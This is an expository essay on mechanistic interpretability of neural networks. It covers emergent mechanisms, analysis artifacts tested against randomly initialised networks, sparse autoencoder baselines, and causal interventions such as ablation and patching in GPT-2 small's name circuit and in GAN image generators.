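Krakauer and colleagues raise a difficulty for applying their view to trained networks. They write that we would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training "programs" it. They contrast this with quartz, whose piezoelectric properties were never a target of design, learning or selection. Language models are trained to predict text, so perhaps nothing inside them should be called emergent.

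That conclusion doesn't follow, because training can target a behaviour without targeting the structure that produces it. Text often repeats itself, so copying lowers the loss, and in that sense training targets copying. But it doesn't target traces or a pair of heads in different layers, since a lookup table could also lower the loss on some texts. Krakauer and colleagues seem to need this distinction, since their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and the filters of visual cells, which evolution or learning shaped for what they do.

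A mechanism can count as emergent even though gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss. A critic might object that training therefore targets the parts as much as the output, but adjusting a weight because of its effect does not specify an organisation in advance. If selection for effects ruled out emergence, it would also rule out bodily organs, which Krakauer and colleagues accept as emergent.

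Whether a mechanism was designed in is a matter of degree. The transformer's designers built in heads that compare queries with keys, so the ability to match vectors is not emergent, but the arrangement in which one head writes information that another head's keys depend on is emergent because it develops during training. If an engineer added a loss term that rewarded a head for attending to the token after an earlier match, the resulting induction head would be partly designed, even though gradient descent had set all its weights.

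### Abilities and mechanisms come apart

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability by the outputs of a series of models, whereas an emergent mechanism is inside a single network, and either can occur without the other.

Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and then found that it had an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues point out that this involved no increase in scale, so it is a possible emergent mechanism without an emergent ability. They are cautious because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they thought the evidence that it caused the network's predictions was weak. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 are a better example, since the evidence for how the network builds them didn't depend on a comparison with smaller networks.

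The opposite case is a 2025 experiment, described by Berti and colleagues, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Small models memorised almost none of the biographical facts, and memorisation rose sharply beyond a certain model size. The jump also appeared in the loss, so a coarse metric didn't create it. This is an emergent ability, but a list of arbitrary facts has no description much shorter than the list itself. The models may have a common routine for looking facts up, which could be an emergent mechanism, but the jump is not evidence that such a routine first appears at the threshold. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to how training divides a model's limited capacity between the biographies and the web text.

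Copying arbitrary tokens is an ability of this kind, and a mechanism produces it. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied can't do it in general, but the two-layer ones can. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with several sequential steps might need at least about as many layers as steps. We can explain why the smaller model lacks this ability from the two-step circuit, but not from a graph of scores.

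### Three hard cases

Compilers such as Tracr translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. Suppose someone uses one to produce the two-head copying circuit, and its weights exactly match those of a trained model. The compiled circuit is a mechanism, and the same simple description predicts what it does. Yet it would be odd to call it emergent, because someone designed its organisation. Krakauer and colleagues observe that all engineered systems have to screen off irrelevant detail, but that because these systems arise by design, people rarely call them emergent. If that is right, two identical circuits can differ in whether they are emergent, just as a natural lake and a reservoir may differ only in their history, and no experiment on the finished networks could tell them apart.

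The first layer of an image network usually contains filters that respond to edges at particular angles. In InceptionV1, each first-layer filter has 147 weights, for a patch of seven by seven pixels in three colours. For one such filter, the description "light on the left, dark on the right" omits most of that detail but still roughly predicts which patches will activate it. Moving the weights to different pixels changes the filter's response, so the response fails the first of Wimsatt's conditions. Before the ReLU, it meets the others because it is a weighted sum. Researchers now expect to find edge filters, and small networks learn them too. These facts make the filters less emergent only if "emergent" means "surprising". A single filter is so simple, though, that it is more natural to treat it as part of the mechanism for detecting curves than as a mechanism itself.

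One weight of a linear regression is the easiest of the three to exclude. Fitting a line to house prices might produce the number 2,000, the extra price for each additional square metre. A fitting procedure found this number and nobody designed it. The number compresses data from thousands of sales, but the fitted model itself has no lower-level detail for a simpler description to leave out. Krakauer and colleagues note that regressions can also show double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They conclude that double descent is not evidence of emergence in neural networks either.

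| | Learned, not designed | Absent in small models, present in large | More than an aggregate | Simpler description that predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained copying circuit | Yes | Yes, from one layer to two | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled copying circuit | No | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Edge filter | Yes | No | Only because position matters | Yes |
| One regression weight | Yes | No | Has no parts | No |

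We need the criteria in both the first and last columns to classify the four examples correctly. Under the first alone, the regression weight would count as emergent, and under the last alone, the compiled circuit would. Only the trained circuit and the edge filter meet both. From here on, a structure is emergent if training produced it without anyone designing it in, and if it supports a simpler description of the network that still predicts the phenomenon in question. The structure doesn't have to appear suddenly, be missing from smaller models or recur in other networks.

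The training history usually shows whether anyone designed a structure into the network. It is much harder to establish whether the simpler description is true of the network, because an analyst supplies that description.

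## How an analyst's method can produce a structure that is not there

A standard analysis can return a plausible description of something that isn't there. In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual statistical procedure of the time identified small volumes of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A brain scan contains thousands of such volumes, and the procedure tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If noise passes a single test one time in twenty, 10,000 tests will yield about 500 false positives.

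*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early transformer language model. The team gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and checked whether any direction correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some correlations were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with some success.

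Méloux and colleagues call a complete analysis a "dead salmon" if it returns an explanation even when the system contains no relevant mechanism. They consider the correlations in random BERT an easy case because the standard correction for multiple tests removes them. That correction doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but a random network gives a similar result.

### Where artifacts come from

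An artifact is a finding that comes from the method, the data or the analyst's choices rather than from what the network learned to compute. The measurement behind it may be accurate. For example, a probe can predict sentiment from the activations of a randomly initialized BERT, and this becomes an artifact only when someone treats such success as evidence that a network has learned about sentiment. Artifacts have at least four sources, and one finding can have several.

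| Source | Possible finding | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A layer encodes parts of speech | Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by telling words apart |
| Untrained architecture | Activations are sums of a few features | Even noise becomes easier to describe this way after passing through a random MLP |
| The method's flexibility | One entry in a sparse autoencoder stands for a concept | Among tens of thousands of entries, some will match the concept by chance |
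| The analyst's choices | The circuit for crocodiles includes a bird detector | The detector enters the circuit with some sets of crocodile photographs but not with others |

Méloux and colleagues classify the failures by what goes wrong in the inference:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the seed or the settings, or the analyst ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
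- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the analyst measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating a successful probe as proof that the network computes what the probe predicts.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, and comparing the trained network with a random one doesn't solve it. If the trained network contains two circuits that each reproduce its behaviour, and random networks contain neither, the comparison rules out neither circuit.

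### Running the same analysis on a random network

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism. The simplest null model for a trained network has the same architecture and random weights. Researchers can make as many of these as they like, which is a luxury that neuroscientists don't have. The test that Méloux and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Express the finding as a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
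2. Make B copies of the network and give each a fresh set of random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to every copy, including the training of any probe or autoencoder, and compute the same score.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and call that number k.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them reaches the trained network's score and about 0.06 if five do. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional 0.05 threshold if none reaches that score. The third step has to include training a new probe for each copy. A probe fitted to the trained network would fail on a random one because the random one arranges its activations differently, so the failure would not show that the structure came from training.

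Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, they compared trained BERT with random versions on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat guessing. Much of the information was already in the vectors for individual words, and it survived a pass through random layers.

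The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of a small language model called Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained token vectors, and only the later layers had random weights. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. They therefore add something, but someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited them with a map that was mostly present in the token vectors. Training also produced the token vectors, so the initial 45% isn't an artifact of the data.

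### Pictures that look like explanations

Researchers in computer vision were already making such comparisons in 2018. Their target was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a classifier's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a map useful for debugging a network has to depend on the network's weights. They illustrate this with the function

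f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient-based method explains the output by its sensitivity to each input, which here is (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights therefore changes the explanation.

Researchers tested attribution maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. They randomised the classifier's weights, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output end backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that two of the methods they tested, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the weights nor the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats their warning that a map can look coherent,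 as an edge detector's output does, and still be unrelated to the model's decision. An analyst who sees a bird outlined in a map may therefore wrongly assume that the network used the bird.

Whether guided backpropagation passed depended on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this time because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from a random network's maps. One likely reason for the different result is that, in a photograph of a single object, a faithful map and a tracing of edges highlight much the same pixels. A faithful method can therefore fail a null test if the test images don't distinguish its maps from edge tracings.

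### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained separate autoencoders on the activations of trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one random version, they replaced all the weights with noise with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

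They also wanted a case in which the method should find nothing, so they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token every time the token occurred.

Each autoencoder was scored on a sample of 100 dictionary entries. For each entry, a language model read passages that switched it on and described what they had in common. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that switched the entry on. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the version with inconsistent tokens stayed near chance. In smaller models, the scores for the trained and random versions were further apart.

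The near-chance result shows that the scoring isn't so lenient that anything passes. It also suggests that the random networks scored high because their entries tracked individual words. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activation, so an autoencoder can devote an entry to the word "although", and that entry is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later entries stand for more abstract properties. In the random models, entries tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, regardless of depth.

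Trained and random networks do differ, but the usual interpretability score does not detect the difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they mention two earlier studies that found a difference. In one, the same kind of score separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models.

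### Autoencoders that are partly random themselves

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. This tests how much of a good score comes from the method's flexibility. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-2B, and each autoencoder had 73,728 dictionary entries. They built three baselines:

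- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when each entry switches on stay random, and the rest learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.

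The baselines' main scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders. For interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On probing, which measures how well a single entry predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On causal editing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. A typical edit transfers some of the values for "Tokyo" to "Paris", and succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

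These baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table gives results for one common autoencoder design at one layer of Gemma, averaged over three seeds.

| Autoencoder | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

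Across the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, full training was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Their claim that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. The weaker claim that some baselines come close still matters, because an autoencoder that scores 0.72 on probing has barely outperformed one with a random dictionary.

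The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still move towards a feature until their cosine is 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature would almost never lie within the permitted range of any starting point. They are right, but an entry may be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. This objection doesn't explain the whole result, though, because when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a new direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

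Their other experiment avoids this difficulty because the true features were known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that misses most of the features. This makes it less surprising that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds learn partly different dictionaries.

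### Circuits that change with the examples

The circuit an analyst finds can depend on which examples of the behaviour they choose. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier evidence that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. For an image classifier, a common method takes, say, 50 photographs of crocodiles, scores each channel (a neuron together with its copies across the image) and keeps the highest-scoring channels in every layer. A different 50 photographs of crocodiles may give different channels.

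Their remedy is to repeat the search 1,000 times, giving each photograph a 60% chance of being left out each time. A channel enters the final circuit only if the repetitions show, with high confidence, that the search would select it more than 95% of the time. Channels that the search almost never selects stay out. The rest are undecided and also stay out. The procedure guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no decided channel would change status if one photograph were added, removed or replaced. The guarantee covers only one such change for photographs, but up to 59 in their language experiments, where they could delete more examples per repetition.

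The stable circuits were smaller. In the image classifier ResNet-101, the best ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and classified 83% of images correctly, while the stable ones kept 34% and classified 95% correctly. When the language model GPT-2 Small had to choose which of two names completes a sentence, the stable circuit kept 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary one, with no loss of accuracy.

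The accuracy figures for images need some care, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile images. The full network scored 78%, lower than either kind of circuit, which suggests that removing channels raises accuracy partly by suppressing the other classes.

It is also unclear whether the discarded channels were artifacts. For the class "digital watch", many of them responded to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. Wrists are not part of the concept of a watch, but the network may well use them to recognise watches, and if it does, they are part of its mechanism. The instability shows that one list of channels depended on the photographs, but someone would have to test a discarded channel to show that it does nothing.

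### Structure that is real but not learned

A defender of these methods can reply that a random network does transform its input, and that an autoencoder may be describing the transformation correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Suppose that the vector x for a token is a sum of a few features, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z is a list of amounts, most of them zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

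Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an autoencoder that recovers z is correct. Heap and colleagues also found that small random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

The reply is right about what the random network contains. A random network can have a mechanism that keeps different words apart, because a mechanism need not come from training, but that mechanism is not emergent. Finding the same structure in a random network is a serious objection to the claim that the model learned the structure, but not to the claim that the model's activations have it.

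A learned mechanism can also depend on structure that the network would have without training. The copying circuit works only if different tokens have distinguishable vectors, since the induction head has to match "urs" with a trace of "urs". A probe for token identity would probably succeed as well on a random transformer as on a trained one, so it would fail the null test, even though the circuit depends on token identity.

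### What passing and failing allow us to conclude

When random networks score as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that the trained network learned the structure. The structure may still be present, though. The score may be too crude, as the interpretability score was for Pythia, or the examples may be unsuitable, as they seem to have been for guided backpropagation. An analyst who still believes the claim needs a measurement that distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

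When the trained network scores higher than the null model, the finding depends on something the null lacks, which varies with how the researchers built it. They can randomise a single block, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use an early checkpoint, and each comparison isolates something different. If the null is poorly matched, the trained network can score higher for the wrong reason. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, untrained Pythia models resembled the trained ones less than random versions with matched weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this was because training changes the overall size of the weights. A finding that beats only the untrained model might therefore reflect that change rather than how the network is organised.

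Testing a method on a random network is most informative when the claim is about a behaviour that the random network doesn't show. A random transformer doesn't systematically favour the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, so it has no mechanism for this kind of copying, and any method that finds one there is wrong. This is a serious problem for methods that can match a proposed algorithm to a random network. Claims about features often don't specify a behaviour, which makes it harder to say what the random network is supposed to lack.

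Even a clear pass doesn't show that the network uses what the analyst found. To find out whether Pythia-160m uses the locations of places found in its later layers, a researcher would have to change the activations that encode them and see whether the output changes.

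## Causal role under intervention

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases, from artificial networks and brains, of information that researchers can read from a system but the system doesn't seem to use. Language models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is seeing from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify it.

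Finding information in the activations tells us even less when the network is an image generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection* that a generator's later layers build the picture from an earlier layer's activations, so those activations must contain information about every tree in it. To find out whether the trees depend on particular units, we have to change those units.

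### Ablation and patching

An intervention sets an internal value by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let f(x) measure the behaviour, for example by how far the score of the right answer exceeds the score of a wrong one. If a researcher overwrites the activation with some value v, we can write the new measurement as f(x; a := v). In an ablation, v is meant to remove the component's contribution, and the effect is

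f(x) − f(x; a := v)

Researchers usually choose v in one of three ways:

- Zero ablation: v = 0.
- Mean ablation: v is the average of a over a reference set of inputs.
- Resampling: v = a(x′), the component's activation on a different input x′.

Setting a component's output to zero may give it a value it never takes, and later layers may rely on its usual average. Replacing the output with its mean over a reference set removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If every reference sentence has a name in the same place, the mean can still carry the information that a name is there, but not which name. Resampling uses a value that the network produces on another input, x′, but it also brings in information from x′, which may favour a different answer.

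Activation patching is the same operation as resampling, usually with x and x′ chosen to differ in one respect, and it can run in either direction. Copying from x′ into x tests whether the behaviour needs the component's normal value:

f(x) − f(x; a := a(x′))

Copying from x into x′ tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back:

f(x′; a := a(x)) − f(x′)

The two tests can disagree. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two parts.

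| How the parts combine | Overwriting one part in the normal run | Restoring one part in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |
| Both parts are needed | The behaviour disappears | Nothing changes |

Whether a part is necessary or sufficient depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A part that is "sufficient" in a patching experiment still depends on everything the researcher left running.

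Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They take pairs of inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and let m be the midpoint between the component's activations on the two. Overwriting the activation on x with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

The normal value has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the value from the other input has a dose of −1. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 0 is a dose of −3. This not only removes the signal for "true" but also pushes the neuron well past its value for "false". Two researchers who both report ablating this neuron may therefore have done quite different things to it.

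### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known use of these methods on a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

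"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output using a technique called path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the network. This separates the head's direct effect on the scores from its effect through other heads. The paper first finds the heads that act directly on the scores, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the early layers. It identifies 26 heads in seven classes.

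| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Leave a trace of the first "John" on the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find the trace of the first and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
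| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly do little until someone removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues then set three tests for the circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is the average for the circuit alone, with every other head mean-ablated. They took the means from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

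*Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

*Completeness* deals with a problem that faithfulness misses. Suppose that a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough. Each of them alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only one leaves out half of what the network does. Removing that circuit reveals the omission, because the network carries on working. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to remain similar after any set of heads K has been taken out of both:

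|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in C

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

*Minimality* requires that, for each head v, there is some set K such that once K is removed, also removing v noticeably changes the result. Every head passed, although removing the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

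Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit passed two tests but failed the hardest version of the third. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone does little to distinguish between candidate circuits.

### How the name circuit has fared

The software toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes this task as the most replicated in circuit discovery and uses the published classes of heads to check six search algorithms. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and shows that its score is highly sensitive to such choices. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness of the 26-head circuit at 0.956 under mean ablation but 0.644 under resampling,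 on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the model.

The size of the circuit also depends on how faithful a researcher requires it to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated search on the same task needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness in an ordinarily trained model, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. The last ten percentage points took fifteen times as many connections as the first 85, which makes it hard to say which connections belong to the mechanism.

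Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. This gap barely affects the overall average because the model is wrong on less than 1% of sentences. A program that always gave the right name would agree with GPT-2 small about 99% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

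Many of the missing influences were in heads that the circuit omits. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of these, each at a specific position in the sentence, and the share of errors reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Whether the additions belong to the mechanism depends on which phenomenon it is meant to explain. The original circuit explains fairly well how GPT-2 small favours the indirect object, but it leaves out parts that matter to how the model chooses between two names, whether or not it chooses correctly.

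### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues had already intervened on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator is trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generators produced pictures of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. A unit here is one channel, so it has a map of activations covering the picture.

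They began by looking for units that matched objects. A separate network labelled every pixel of a generated picture as tree, door, table and so on. They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the picture, kept the region where its activation passed a threshold, and compared this with the labelled region:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched varied in colour, material and viewpoint. This is still only a correlation, so they went on to intervene. They either set chosen units to zero or set them to a constant, the units' average activation where the object is present. If s measures how much of the object a picture contains, the average causal effect is

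E[s(picture with units switched on)] − E[s(picture with units switched off)]

Single units had limited effects, so an optimiser was used to find combinations of units with large effects. Usually, 20 of a layer's 512 units were kept.

Switching off the tree units in a generator of church images removed trees but left the buildings intact, and switching off more of these units removed more trees. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units was enough to remove most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Alternatively, chairs may depend on more than 20 units, or later layers may fill them back in. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the effect.

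One control suggests that these results don't come from disturbing the network in general. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that produced visible flaws, a standard measure of distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

In the most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units, at the same strength, in different places in pictures of churches. A door appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, angle and style suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on trees. They followed the change through the later layers and found that it grew along the way, but affected the final layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. The door units therefore contribute a signal that later layers turn into a door or suppress, depending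 on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers do this.

The absence of a door in the sky should not count against the door units. The constant is a normal activation for these units, so the experiment meets the 2021 account of mechanisms' requirement that an intervention stay within the usual range. But door units presumably never reach that value in the middle of the sky in an ordinary run. An intervention can combine values that are each normal into a state that never occurs.

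*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still presents the two-step method as a way to find which units cause an object to appear. Hu and colleagues cite the interventions as evidence that some interpretable units have a function. They also report that, in vision networks, how selectively a unit responds poorly predicts its importance, and that which units look interpretable depends on the choice to examine single units rather than other directions. These findings weaken the matching step as evidence of a mechanism, but they weaken the removal and insertion results much less, because those results don't rely on the match.

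### Knowing that a part matters and knowing what it does

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If intervening on a component changes a behaviour, the component matters to that behaviour, but several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change.

When Wang and colleagues removed the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the logit difference changed sign, so the model favoured the wrong name, "John". Yet the block isn't in their circuit, which contains only attention heads, and they did not work out its role. It may prepare the token vectors in a way that every later head needs, in which case it would be just as important for unrelated text, such as a recipe. The large effect of removing it is therefore almost no evidence of how the model finds the right name.

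Identifying a component's causal role requires an experiment for which rival accounts predict different results. The S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to "John", but they could do so by passing on either the word itself or the position where it first occurred. In an ordinary sentence, both signals lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues constructed sentences in which the two signals led to different answers, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences into normal runs. The table gives the resulting logit differences. A reversed signal points to "Mary" instead of "John".

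| | Normal position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal word signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated word | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed word signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal reduces the model's performance by between 4.4 and 4.9, and reversing the word signal reduces it by about 2. The heads therefore transmit both signals, and the position signal has the larger effect. Ablating the heads would have shown only that performance depends on them.

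The same method unexpectedly showed that the induction heads contribute to the name circuit mainly by passing the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads, rather than by copying a token. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from the induction and duplicate-token heads that carried the wrong position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. A head can evidently have different roles in different mechanisms.

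An account of roles should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the account still passed a test it could have failed.

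### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effect in favour of the right answer. This was because the backup heads now raised the score of "Mary" and the negative heads lowered it less than before, with one even starting to raise it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this change in a single backup head. In the intact model, the head already attends to "Mary" but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. With the name movers removed, it contributes 0.21.

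Researchers call this self-repair, though the network's weights don't change. Later components perform the same computations on altered inputs. This compensation can make a component look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues compare it with a case from neuroscience in which an intervention makes a brain region look more important than it is. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain makes the bird's singing deteriorate at once, but if a lesion permanently destroys the region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing exaggerates the region's own contribution because it also disturbs other regions downstream.

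Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards spare capacity. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no spare parts. On their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition goes too, and it looks as if something has stepped in to help. If λ is the dose of the earlier component's signal, a later component r contributes

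E(λ) = own + γλ

When γ is negative, r counteracts the signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, r contributes −0.5 in the normal run (λ = 1) and +0.5 when the signal is removed (λ = 0). The total rises by 1, even though r follows the same rule in both runs.

The tests covered four language models judging statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

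Counterweights may not explain all of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two responses in the language model Pythia-410M. When researchers remove the heads that retrieve a token, backup heads contribute more, and heads that had been suppressing the copied token suppress it less. When they cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to these later heads, the suppressing heads still respond but the backup heads hardly do. The backup response therefore depends on more than the loss of a direct signal.

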